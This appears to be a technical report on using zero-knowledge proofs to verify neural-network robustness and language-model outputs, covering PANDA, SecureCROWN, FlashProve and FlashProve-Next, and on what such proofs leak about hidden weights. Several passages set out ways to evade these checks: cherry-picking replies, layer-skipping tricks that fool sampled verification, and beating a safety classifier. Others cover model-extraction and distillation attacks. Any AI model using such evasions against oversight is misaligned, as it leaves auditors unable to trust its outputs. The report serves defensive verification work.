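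|---|---|---|
| Region | within 0.1 of (1, 0.5) | the value |
| Architecture | two inputs, two ReLU neurons, one output | the value |
| Specification | output at most 0 | the value |
| Weights | 1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, −0.5 | a commitment |
| Ranges of the neurons | 0.3 to 0.7 and 1.3 to 1.7 | a commitment |
| Lines enclosing ReLU | slope 1 through the origin | a commitment |
| Formula for the output | 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ | a commitment |
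| Final limit | −0.05 | a commitment, and a proof that it is at most 0 |

The verifier doesn't learn whether the model passed narrowly or by a wide margin.

### What PANDA costs and what it misses

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA mainly on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each proof covers the region around one image, and the times are averages on a single processor core.

| Layers × width | Activation | Proving | Verifying | Proof size | CROWN alone |
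|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s |
| 3 × 1,024 | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 0.47 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters, and the slowest proof for a network of that size took under six minutes. On the networks 1,024 neurons wide, proving takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN with the weights visible, and verifying takes 20 to 50 times as long. A regulator who had the weights could run CROWN in half a second, so the extra time comes from keeping them secret. At 226 seconds per region, certifying 10,000 images, one region each, would take one core 26 days, although the work is easy to divide among machines.

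Most of the proving time goes into lookups. In the three-layer ReLU network, they took about 62% of it, compared with 8% for matrix multiplication. This is consistent with Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), who identify non-linear functions as the main bottleneck in zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning.

The proving times in the table come from code that doesn't hide the weights. For simplicity, Zhong and colleagues used versions of the underlying protocols without zero knowledge, and they warn against using the code to protect a confidential model. They estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would lengthen proving by only a small constant factor. That seems plausible, since such versions exist and mostly add random masks to the same calculations.

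PANDA also can't prove every true claim, because CROWN can't certify them all. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so any method that runs fast on all of them will probably miss some true claims. In a benchmark with 100 tests per model, CROWN certified 54 for a classifier of medical questions, 18 for a controller that chooses safe actions for a lunar lander, and 3 for a model that tells robots' text from humans'. PANDA proved every claim that CROWN had certified. The benchmark doesn't show whether the remaining claims were false or were true ones that CROWN couldn't certify, so a regulator can't treat a missing certificate as evidence that a model is fragile. An accepted certificate isn't fully conclusive either, because Zhong and colleagues checked the effect of rounding by experiment and have not proved that it is harmless.

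### Other ways to hide the weights

The main predecessor, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), certifies individual fairness, roughly the requirement that a model treat similar people alike, by reducing it to a question about robustness. According to Luck and colleagues, each client receives a decision and a proven lower limit on a fairness parameter for that client's own data. The client learns a number, whereas PANDA's verifier learns only that the model passed. Because the certificate concerns the client's own case, a company can't pass by tuning its model to a known test set, but the certificate gives no guarantee before the model is in use.

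FairProof is limited to tiny networks because it works through the possible combinations of neuron states. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula. Twenty neurons have up to about a million combinations, and 40 have up to about a trillion. Zhong and colleagues put FairProof's practical limit at around 100 parameters. They ran FairProof and PANDA on one of FairProof's own models, after rewriting an unreleased part of FairProof. FairProof took 66 seconds to make the proof and PANDA took 35, but FairProof's proof was far smaller (19 kilobytes against 4 megabytes) and took 0.02 seconds to check instead of 1.2. On the smallest digit network, with 20 neurons per hidden layer, FairProof's preparation took over half an hour, and then all five attempts at the main proof ran out of time or memory.

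Azkaban, a 2026 system by Das and colleagues, also avoids working through combinations, but it describes regions by their shape. It uses abstract interpretation. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this method replaces the exact set of values a network can produce with a simpler shape certain to contain it. If the shape satisfies the specification, so does the network. Azkaban's shapes are zonotopes, which are stretched and slanted boxes. In the small network, the possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form a diamond with corners at (0.7, 1.5), (0.5, 1.3), (0.3, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.7). A zonotope matches the diamond exactly, while interval arithmetic uses the surrounding rectangle, whose extra corner at (0.7, 1.3) caused the failure. Multiplying by weights and adding biases never makes a zonotope less accurate, so only the activation functions introduce approximation.

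According to Zhong and colleagues, PANDA generates proofs faster than Azkaban and its proofs are much smaller, but Azkaban guarantees that rounding cannot cause a false claim to be accepted. That guarantee may well be worth the extra time to an auditor who suspects the owner of cheating, since an owner who can choose the weights could look for a model that passes only because of rounding.

SecureCROWN, which Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, developed, hides the question as well as the model. A patient, say, could have a hospital's model checked on their own record without showing the hospital the record. The two sides split every number into random-looking shares and run CROWN jointly on the shares. Here too the cases of ReLU were a problem, mainly because every comparison of hidden numbers costs time. Song and colleagues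 compute the slope of the enclosing lines with one formula that covers all cases:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u)}{\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-l)+\epsilon_s}$$

This expression is zero if the neuron is always off, almost exactly 1 if it is always on, and the slope of the upper line otherwise. The small constant ε_s prevents division by zero. SecureCROWN agreed with ordinary CROWN on every test and took between 0.1 and 200 seconds. For its largest network, with ten layers of 200 neurons, the parties exchanged 604 megabytes and needed 31 gigabytes of data prepared in advance.

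SecureCROWN has a serious weakness for oversight. Its security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol, so a dishonest owner could enter the shares of a better model. The result also can't convince a third party. The person asking learns the limit (−0.05 in the small network), not just whether it passes. With a very small radius, that limit is almost exactly the difference between two of the model's scores, so each query reveals about as much as a query to the model would. SecureCROWN suits parties who trust each other to follow the protocol but can't share data, such as a hospital and a patient, while a regulator checking a company needs something more like PANDA.

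Another approach takes less computation but doesn't guarantee the result for the whole region. Han's undergraduate thesis, *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (2025), uses verifiable randomness to choose inputs and proves the network's behaviour on those. If 1,000 random neighbours of an input all get the same classification, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of its neighbours get a different one. This might be enough for typing errors, but it is much weaker against an attacker, who will search for the neighbours that get a different classification rather than choose at random.

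### How far this is from a language model

PANDA's largest network has 2.9 million parameters. Llama-3 8B, which is small compared with frontier language models, has about 2,800 times as many. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, from noze, reports that proving a single token of Llama-3 8B's output takes 150 seconds on one core. PANDA takes longer than that to certify one region of a four-layer digit classifier. The comparison is rough because the systems and machines differ, but the gap makes sense because running a model on one input sends a single list of numbers through each layer, while CROWN multiplies whole matrices for every pair of layers. CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, so a network twice as wide takes about eight times as long.

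Language models also contain operations that PANDA doesn't cover, because it handles only plain feed-forward networks with ReLU or S-shaped activation functions. The attention layers of a language model multiply hidden values by one another, and many models use an activation function called SiLU, which isn't S-shaped because it dips below zero before it rises. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) covers SiLU, normalisation and softmax (the function that turns attention scores into proportions), but only for single runs. To certify a region, an owner would need valid enclosing lines for each of these operations and an efficient way to prove them without revealing cases.

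Faster cryptography would not be enough, because CROWN's limits tend to get looser with depth. In Song and colleagues' tests at a radius of 0.015, CROWN certified all 99 images for a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, but only 30 of 99 for a seven-layer network with 256 neurons per layer. The deeper network may have been less robust, but each extra layer of enclosing lines also loosens the limits. If CROWN's limit for a large model is too loose to certify anything in ordinary software, the owner has no certified property to prove in zero knowledge.

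## What does a proof about a single output show?

Certifying a whole region of inputs is out of reach for large language models today, but a provider can prove what a model did with one input. The proof concerns a request x and a reply y. In its fullest form, the owner proves that it knows parameters θ and random bits ρ for which

$$\mathsf{com}=\mathsf{Commit}(\theta;\rho)\;\wedge\; y=f_\theta(x)\;\wedge\; C(x,y)=1$$

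The policy check C returns 1 if the reply is acceptable and 0 if not. A verifier who sees the commitment com, the request x, the reply y and the check C learns that the committed model gives y in response to x and that y passes the check.

For a chatbot, the middle condition means little unless the commitment fixes the system prompt along with the weights. The system prompt is the set of secret instructions that the provider usually puts before the user's message. If the provider could choose a new system prompt for every proof, it could write any reply it liked, instruct the model to repeat it word for word, and prove that the certified model produced it.

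Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so a provider can generate several replies and prove only the one it prefers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten. A provider that screens its replies and makes up to three attempts would show an evaluator a dangerous answer only once in a thousand requests, and every reply would come with a valid proof. Screening and retrying is a good safety measure if the provider also does it for ordinary users, but the evaluator can't tell from the proofs whether it does.

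### Hidden requests, replies and policies

If a regulator has no right to read the conversations, the owner can make both x and y part of the witness. The proof then shows only that *some* conversation with the committed model passed the check, and the owner could have made up a harmless one. To prevent this, the statement has to include commitments to real conversations. For example, a patient's app could publish a commitment to each conversation as it happens, and the owner would prove that the conversation behind a given commitment passed. The regulator should also choose which commitments the owner has to provide proofs for, or the owner can leave out the bad conversations.

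Hiding only the request weakens the proof in another way. Someone who publishes an outrageous reply, with a proof that a well-known chatbot wrote it, may have asked the chatbot to repeat that exact text. Hiding only the reply makes sense when the reply might be dangerous. An evaluator could send a question about making a toxin and learn that the reply passed the check without anyone circulating the text. But the evaluator can't notice if the check was wrong without seeing the reply.

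Providers also have a reason to hide the policy, because people who know exactly what a filter looks for can write around it. The owner then commits to the rule as well. If κ stands for the rule's contents and ρ′ for fresh random bits, the last condition becomes

$$\mathsf{com}_C=\mathsf{Commit}(\kappa;\rho')\;\wedge\; C_\kappa(x,y)=1$$

The verifier learns only that some committed rule accepted the reply. A rule that accepts everything would also yield a valid proof. The commitment does show that the provider used the same rule for every customer and hasn't changed it since last month. The verifier needs more evidence to judge whether the rule is any good. An auditor could read the rule and sign com_C, or the owner could prove that the rule rejects every item on a published list of bad replies.

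The check is often a neural network classifier, which scores a reply for danger and accepts it if the score is below a limit. The proof shows that the classifier gave that verdict, so its value as evidence of safety depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier misses 10% of dangerous replies and wrongly rejects 1% of safe ones. About one accepted reply in 9,900 is then dangerous, and its proof is as valid as the others. A dishonest provider that holds both the classifier and the model that writes the replies could make this rate much higher by searching for dangerous replies that the classifier misses.

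### How to prove a language model's run

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, passes the lists through its layers and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule uses the scores to pick the next token, and the simplest rule picks the token with the highest score. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, with non-linear steps such as softmax in between.

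The provider commits to the weights once. For each reply, it proves that all the numbers from the run are consistent with one another. It uses the sum-check protocol for matrix products, as PANDA does. Each sum-check ends with one claim about a layer's weights and another about the layer's inputs. The provider proves the first against the weight commitment. The second is a claim about the previous layer's output, so the provider can prove it with another sum-check, and so on back to the request. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, FlashProve runs about 2,000 sum-checks to prove one inference.

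Non-linear steps need lookups. *DeepProve*, open-source software that can prove complete runs of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2, uses a lookup method called logup, which turns a question about lists into one about fractions. Suppose a hidden list contains 2, 2 and 5, and the public table contains the numbers from 0 to 7. The provider commits to the list and to the number of times each table entry occurs in it. The verifier then picks a random number λ and checks that

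$$\frac{1}{\lambda-2}+\frac{1}{\lambda-2}+\frac{1}{\lambda-5}=\frac{2}{\lambda-2}+\frac{1}{\lambda-5}$$

The left side has one fraction for each item in the hidden list, and the right side has one for each table entry in use. If the list contained a 9, the left side would include 1/(λ − 9). No combination of table entries can reproduce that term, so the two sides would differ for almost every λ. The softmax table holds pairs, each a number and its exponential, and the provider packs each pair into a single number.

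A model has to write its reply one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The proof can be faster because, once the reply exists, the provider can process all its positions in one pass and show that the sampling rule allows each token given those before it. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists this among the design choices that make FlashProve fast.

### FlashProve

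Earlier systems include zkLLM, which handled models with up to 13 billion parameters in 2024, and the non-interactive system described in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). FlashProve works on a much larger model. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning its layers contain many alternative sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. The figures below come from Pogorelec and Razzaq.

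| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Hardware for proving | one H100 GPU, 24 processor cores, about 290 GB of memory |
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, 17 for a single request |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB, plus a 6.5 MB commitment that the client downloads once |
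| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | 72 to 94 times |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier system to prove this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival system, points out that FlashProve's figures, unlike PANDA's published times, also include the time needed to hide the weights.

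A proof for a single request takes about a minute. Proving requests in batches uses the GPU much more efficiently, but each batch takes almost four minutes, so a user would normally read the reply long before the proof arrived. A provider is unlikely to prove every reply because of the extra GPU time. Even if it proved only one reply in a hundred, chosen at random by its customers, its GPU costs would rise by 70 to 95%.

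The prototype is also limited to 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words. This is enough for a short question and answer but not for a long document or an AI agent that works for hours. Llama 4 Maverick's weights are public, so the test had no secret to protect. Constantin quotes Anthropic's description of the release as "intermediate progress".

FlashProve proved a version of the model whose weights a third party had compressed to 4 bits each, while the ordinary serving it was compared with used 8-bit numbers. If evaluators test the 8-bit model and the provider commits to the 4-bit one, the proofs link users' replies to a model that nobody evaluated. The two versions will usually behave alike, but the certificate should still name the one the provider will prove.

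### Why a commitment can wear out

One FlashProve commitment covers only about 16 million requests, probably because of a general limit on commitments built from hash functions. The independent researcher Liang Song states this limit as a lemma in *FlashProve-Next* (2026).

In such a scheme, the owner turns a row of weights into a polynomial, computes the polynomial's values at many points, and commits to those values. Each proof reveals a few of them so that the verifier can check its claims against the commitment. Take the two output weights 1 and −0.5 from the small network, which become the line 1 − 1.5r. Two revealed values determine a line, and so give away both weights. To prevent this, the owner can add a random term that doesn't change the values at 0 and 1:

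$$w(r)=1-1.5r+c\,r(r-1)$$

If c is a secret random number, one revealed value gives the verifier no information about the weights. Two values are enough to cancel c and leave an equation in the weights alone, and three determine c and all the weights. With more random terms, the owner can safely reveal more values, but always a finite number. Adding fresh random masks to each proof doesn't remove this limit, because the verifier still has to read the same committed values.

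The main proof in *Sable* isn't zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights, so *Sable* recommends its current system only for open-weight models.

A provider that proved a million replies a day would use up a FlashProve commitment in 16 days. Making a new one takes only 39 minutes, but it may break the link to an audit. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this link as a foundation for transparency. If the auditor signed the old commitment, the provider must either have the new one signed or prove that both contain the same weights.

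Song avoids the limit by keeping the committed values inside the proof. The verifier knows which positions the owner used but sees only a zero-knowledge proof that the values there match the commitment. The owner can therefore reuse the commitment indefinitely, but the proof is more complicated.

### Proving the model that actually runs

FlashProve-Next, Song's own design, also addresses a mismatch between proofs and real services. Song notes that zkLLM, zkGPT and FlashProve all prove an integer version of the model, while providers usually serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Over a long reply, the two versions' results can diverge enough to produce different tokens. An honest provider then can't produce a proof for the reply it sent.

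In FlashProve-Next, the provider serves the model as usual and records its intermediate results. Afterwards, it commits to the record and proves that a random selection of the calculations is correct to within a permitted rounding error. The commitment also fixes the system prompt and a secret key that generates the model's random choices, so the provider can't invent a system prompt later. However, the provider adds its own random number to each request, so it can still try several numbers and pick among the replies.

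A zero-knowledge claim is only as strong as the list of things the simulator gets, and Song's list is unusually explicit. The simulator may see:

- what the service already returns to the customer, including the reply and the number of hidden reasoning tokens
- the commitment and any updates to it
- public upper limits on the model's size
- the provider's public rules on refusals and deadlines
- a public log of outages.

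Everything else should stay hidden, including the weights, the number of layers and their width, the type of attention, the choice of experts, the number formats, the system prompt and the model's private reasoning. This would hide far more than PANDA does, because PANDA's verifier knows the whole architecture.

FlashProve-Next establishes a weaker statement because the provider proves only a sample. It accepts a run if the share of bad calculations and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule are both below public limits, which are 50% by default.

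| Limit on bad calculations or tokens | Random samples | Relative cost of proving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The 315 samples are drawn from three pools, 105 from each. If half the items in a pool are bad, 105 random picks miss them all with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would still have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of avoiding detection. A provider that secretly uses a cheaper model for the whole reply has practically no chance, because nearly all its calculations would be bad.

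The check can easily miss a small change. Changing one token in a health chatbot's 1,000-token reply might turn a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg. With 105 random picks, the check would miss that token about nine times in ten, and a provider that failed the check could try again. Song explicitly excludes such small tampering from the guarantee because it saves the provider no computation. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who worries about paying for an expensive model and getting a cheap one, but it is a serious gap for a safety regulator, who may care about a single sentence.

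Checking calculations separately creates another weakness. In an early version, a provider could skip half the layers and record zeros as the inputs to the missing calculations. Any weight times zero is zero, so almost every calculation was technically correct. This saved 38% of the computation, while the check counted only about 0.01% of calculations as bad. Song fixed this by also counting a calculation as bad if something shortly before it was bad. But a related trick zeroes the model's record of the earlier text above a certain layer. Song estimates that this could still save about 70% of the computation for reading the text while keeping the bad share near 4%. Song calls this attack exotic because its only purpose is to fool the checker, but a regulator who suspects deliberate deception would have to take it seriously.

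Only part of FlashProve-Next exists so far. Song has published a working prover and verifier. In tests on five models, the rounding limits never rejected an honest calculation in about 3.8 million checks. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. That proof used only 153 samples, in a mode where someone outside the company supplies the random seed. The largest live test, on a model with 30 billion parameters, made the relevant weights public.

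The secrecy claims are even less complete, and the long list of protected secrets is mainly a design goal. Song has not yet proved that the faster prover is zero-knowledge, and leaves hiding which of several architectures a provider uses to future work. The current public settings also reveal the rough dimensions of ordinary models.

### Adding the policy check

These systems concentrate on showing which model wrote a reply. The closest they come to a policy check is how FlashProve-Next handles output formats. A developer can give the model a public schema, which might require a "dose" field with a whole number from 0 to 40. The design checks every token against the schema exactly, with no 50% allowance. A reply with a dose of 50 would fail, even though the proof might miss the same change in ordinary text. But a customer who has the schema doesn't need a proof that the reply fits it, and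 fitting the schema doesn't show that 40 mg is a safe dose for a particular patient.

Checking the meaning of a reply would normally require a classifier. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version but suggests that a provider could commit to one as a separate model. The provider would then make two proofs, one that the main model wrote y and another that the classifier's score for y was below the limit. If the verifier can see x and y, it only needs to check that both proofs refer to the same text. If the text is secret, both proofs must use the same commitment to it. Otherwise, the provider could run the classifier on a different reply.

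Finding a classifier whose verdict a regulator would accept is probably harder than doing the extra proving work. FlashProve's proving work grows with the number of parameters used for each token, so a classifier a tenth as large as the active part of the main model should add very roughly a tenth to that work.

Refusals need proofs too. FlashProve-Next accepts an empty reply if a public code indicates that an external classifier blocked the request before the main model ran. The first version doesn't prove the classifier's verdict, so a customer who receives that code has to trust the provider that the block was real.

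## How much do the proved statements themselves say about the parameters?

A true statement about hidden parameters rules out every set of parameters that would make it false. A passed audit, a refusal and a chatbot's reply all depend on the hidden weights, so an outsider can infer something about the weights from any of them. Zero knowledge allows a statement to reveal this information by definition, because the simulator is given the statement. However good the cryptography is, how much the owner reveals depends on what it agrees to prove.

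### Cutting down the possible weights

Take a model with two hidden weights that gives an input (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Each possible model is a point on a plane with coordinates w₁ and w₂. If the owner proves that the score at x is at most t, the weights must lie in

$$\{(w_1,w_2):\ w_1x_1+w_2x_2\le t\}$$

which is everything on one side of a straight line.

Suppose the verifier knows from the start that both weights are between −1 and 1, so the model lies in a square of area 4. The true weights are −0.7 and −0.2. The owner now proves, for three inputs in turn, that the score is at most 0:

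| Input | Condition on the weights | Area left |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | w₁ ≤ w₂ | 1 |
| (0, 1) | w₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 |

Three proofs have eliminated seven-eighths of the square. A fourth proof, for the input (1, 0), would eliminate nothing, because no point in the remaining triangle has a positive w₁. The same kind of statement can reveal a lot or nothing, depending on what the verifier already knows.

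Exact scores reveal far more than limits do. If a proof shows that the score at (1, 0.5) is exactly −0.8, the possible models all lie on a line, and a second exact score, such as one at (0, 1), determines both weights. A linear model with a thousand weights needs a thousand such scores. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the study of recovering a model from its outputs to Tramèr and colleagues, and credits them with copying linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks through the models' public interfaces in 2016.

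In a neural network, the boundary between possible and impossible weights is curved and has billions of dimensions, but each proved statement still rules out some settings. Statements about the model's behaviour can never determine the weights completely, because an owner can swap two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. This remaining uncertainty gives the owner little protection, since both versions would be equally useful to a thief.

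### Ten questions about one hidden number

Now suppose that the model's score on some input is a hidden number s between 0 and 1, and that the verifier may ask for a proof of "s is at least t" for any t it likes. Say s is 0.637. The verifier starts with t = 0.5 and gets a proof, so s is in the upper half. It asks about 0.75, and the owner can't produce a proof, so s lies between 0.5 and 0.75. It asks about 0.625 and gets a proof. Each answer halves the range, and after ten questions the verifier knows that s is between 0.6367 and 0.6377, a range of width

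$$2^{-10}=\frac{1}{1024}$$

Only four of the ten answers are proofs. The other six are refusals, and the verifier learned just as much from them. The definition of zero knowledge doesn't cover refusals, because it concerns only what a verifier sees when the statement is true.

An owner who sometimes refuses questions it could answer only slows the verifier, who can ask again. Technical failures also leak information if they depend on hidden numbers. Song calculates that even if honest proofs failed for numerical reasons only once in about a million replies, an attacker could learn something by sending about a million requests. For this reason, failures in FlashProve-Next depend only on public information.

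If the owner picks the threshold, that choice may reveal roughly what the error rate is, without the verifier asking anything. A company that could prove an error rate below 4% would normally advertise it, so if it proves only "below 5%", its competitors can guess that the true rate is between 4% and 5%.

### How much fits into a yes or a no

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A series of k answers has 2ᵏ possible patterns, so it can raise the verifier's chance of guessing the hidden weights by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. The model in the FlashProve test has 400 billion parameters of 4 bits each, or 1.6 trillion bits. At a million answers a day, a verifier would need more than 4,000 years to collect that many bits, even if every question split the remaining possibilities evenly. Most audit questions split them unevenly and so reveal less. If the verifier is already 99%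 sure that a model will pass, the result carries only 0.08 bits on average.

*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of count to a scheme for supervising American banks. A bank that proves ten pass-or-fail conditions every quarter reveals at most 40 bits a year. Studying all the answers together can't extract more than that, because forty yes-or-no answers have only 2⁴⁰ possible patterns. The paper raises the concern that it might, since the answers all depend on the same weights, but any correlation between the answers lowers the total.

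Uddin and colleagues also consider 40 bits far too few to reconstruct a model with even a modest number of parameters. That is true of a language model, but their demonstration uses a logistic regression with four inputs. With the usual constant term, it has five parameters, so 40 bits would allow eight bits for each, enough to narrow its value to one of 256 intervals. A supervisor's ten conditions are unlikely to be that informative, but the bit count alone doesn't protect a model this small. The demonstration also publishes more than pass or fail results. It splits 32,768 mortgage applications into 32 batches of 1,024 and publishes counts with a separate proof for each batch. A single count out of 1,024 can carry about ten bits.

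A few yes-or-no answers can reveal a small fact about a model even when they are far too few to recover its weights. The number of errors a model makes on 1,000 test cases has only 1,001 possible values, so asking whether it falls below each of ten well-chosen thresholds is enough to find it exactly. Or suppose a regulator has a list of 1,024 dangerous requests and the model handles all but one safely. The regulator asks for a proof that the first half of the list contains no failures, then keeps halving whichever part contains the failure. Ten answers identify the request the model fails on. If the owner publishes its proofs and its refusals to give them, everyone else can identify that request too.

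Robustness certificates can also show an attacker where a model may be weak. If a company publishes certificates for 95 of 100 images, the attacker knows to try the other five first. Some of those five may also be robust, because CROWN can't certify every true claim, but the attacker has far fewer images to try.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how much each bit matters. For example, a single bit can reveal whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

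### What the model's answers give away

A proof of inference makes the model's answer part of the public statement, and answers contain much more information than a pass or fail. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 17 bits, so a reply of 1,000 tokens can carry up to 17,000. Real text is predictable and carries far fewer, but a customer can collect millions of replies. The proof doesn't stop the customer from using them to build a copy of the model. If anything, it helps, because it guarantees that the replies came from the real model rather than a cheaper substitute.

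*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, distinguishes exact extraction, which recovers a model's parameters, from functional imitation, which trains a cheaper model on the original's answers.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known exact extraction from a large commercial model. The attack recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns a list of h numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary, which is much larger than h. If a model had h = 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. Someone who collected enough lists could see that they fill only two dimensions, which reveals h. The tilt of the plane reveals the layer's weights, up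 to a change of coordinates. For ada and babbage, h was 1,024 and 2,048.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities) for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this to push four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with a fifth token that stayed there throughout. They also found a method that didn't need log-probabilities. They used repeated halving, as in the example with the hidden number 0.637, to find how much they had to raise a token's score to make it the model's first choice. This took about ten queries per score and gave about seven bits of precision. A better version adjusted many tokens at once, so each answer picked out one token among many and could carry more than one bit. It took 3.7 queries per score and gave 18 bits of precision.

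The attack reached only the last layer, which in a model the size of LLaMA 7B holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and many providers have since restricted access to log-probabilities.

Exact extraction has not advanced far since then. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) refines the recovery of the last layer and looks one layer deeper, where it can detect the size of a bottleneck but not the weights. In theory the danger is larger. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker can efficiently copy certain models if the interface returns the probability of every token. Real interfaces that return probabilities usually give only the top 5 or 20. The paper works out which probability lists remain possible after such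 an answer, which is the same exercise as finding the triangle of possible weights. If the interface returns true probabilities and the visible tokens add up to 99%, the only uncertainty is how the remaining 1% is divided among the other tokens.

Secrets that contain less information are easier to extract. *From Models to Services* describes LLMmap, a tool that can tell which of 42 model versions an application uses from only eight interactions, with over 95% accuracy, even if the application has a secret system prompt. Identifying one version out of 42 takes about 5.4 bits of information.

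Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is the most useful part of a reply for someone trying to copy the model. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic found a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. A model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, so summaries make a copy worse but are still very useful to a copier.

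A model owner can avoid most of this in an audit by not publishing the model's outputs. South and colleagues compare two ways to package a test result. The owner can publish one proof per test case, including the model's output, and let anyone calculate the score. But the outputs could help someone train a copycat model. Alternatively, the owner can calculate the score inside a further proof and reveal only the score. That takes more computation, and someone has to audit the scoring code. It also prevents outsiders from finding problems that the auditor didn't look for. With the individual outputs, they might discover that a face-recognition model with good overall accuracy does much worse on women or on people with darker skin.

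### Can a provider prove a reply it has deliberately altered?

Some defences against imitation make replies slightly wrong or less informative. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect that a customer is copying the model. This conflicts with proving the exact output. If the provider changes the reply after the model has run, y is no longer f_θ(x), so no valid proof exists, and sending the reply without one alerts the suspect. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A missing proof would be a far more reliable signal than those checks.

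The provider can keep the defence by making it part of the committed computation. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests one such defence, a second model that paraphrases every reply. A provider could commit to both models and prove that the first produced the reply and the second paraphrased it. Song suggests the same approach for summaries of a model's reasoning. Carlini and colleagues describe a decoy that could also be included in the committed computation, where the owner adds fake dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

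A defence that targets only suspects is harder to combine with a proof. The committed rule would have to include a secret condition, such as "degrade the reply if this account looks suspicious", and the proof would have to hide whether the condition applied. This is technically possible, but it would undermine the reason customers want proofs. An honest customer whom the provider suspects by mistake would receive a degraded reply with a valid proof, and could not tell it from a normal reply.

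So exact proofs remove some defences, namely secret changes to particular customers' replies. The loss may be small, because it is unclear how well such changes work. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examined antidistillation sampling, which steers a model towards tokens that make its replies less useful for training a copy. In the original tests, it cut the copy's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the original model's by about 20%. But the altered replies often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training, which the original tests assumed a copier would not do, raised the copy's accuracy considerably.

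The defences in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) appear to work better. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that they cut the data copiers harvest by 90 to 99%. According to 许, they restrict access to the model's reasoning, block attempts to extract it and penalise accounts that keep trying. None of them requires the provider to falsify a reply, so a provider could use them alongside exact proofs. The first version of FlashProve-Next doesn't cover log-probabilities, so a provider wouldn't have to bring back the numbers that Carlini and colleagues exploited.

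### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to limit what a series of clever questions can reveal is to agree on all of them beforehand. Ten thresholds fixed in advance and evenly spaced between 0 and 1 locate a hidden score to within 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 if each threshold is chosen using the previous answers. However, fixing the questions prevents the auditor from following up a suspicious result with a more specific one. A reasonable compromise might be to fix the routine questions and let the auditor add a few more if it records the reason for each.

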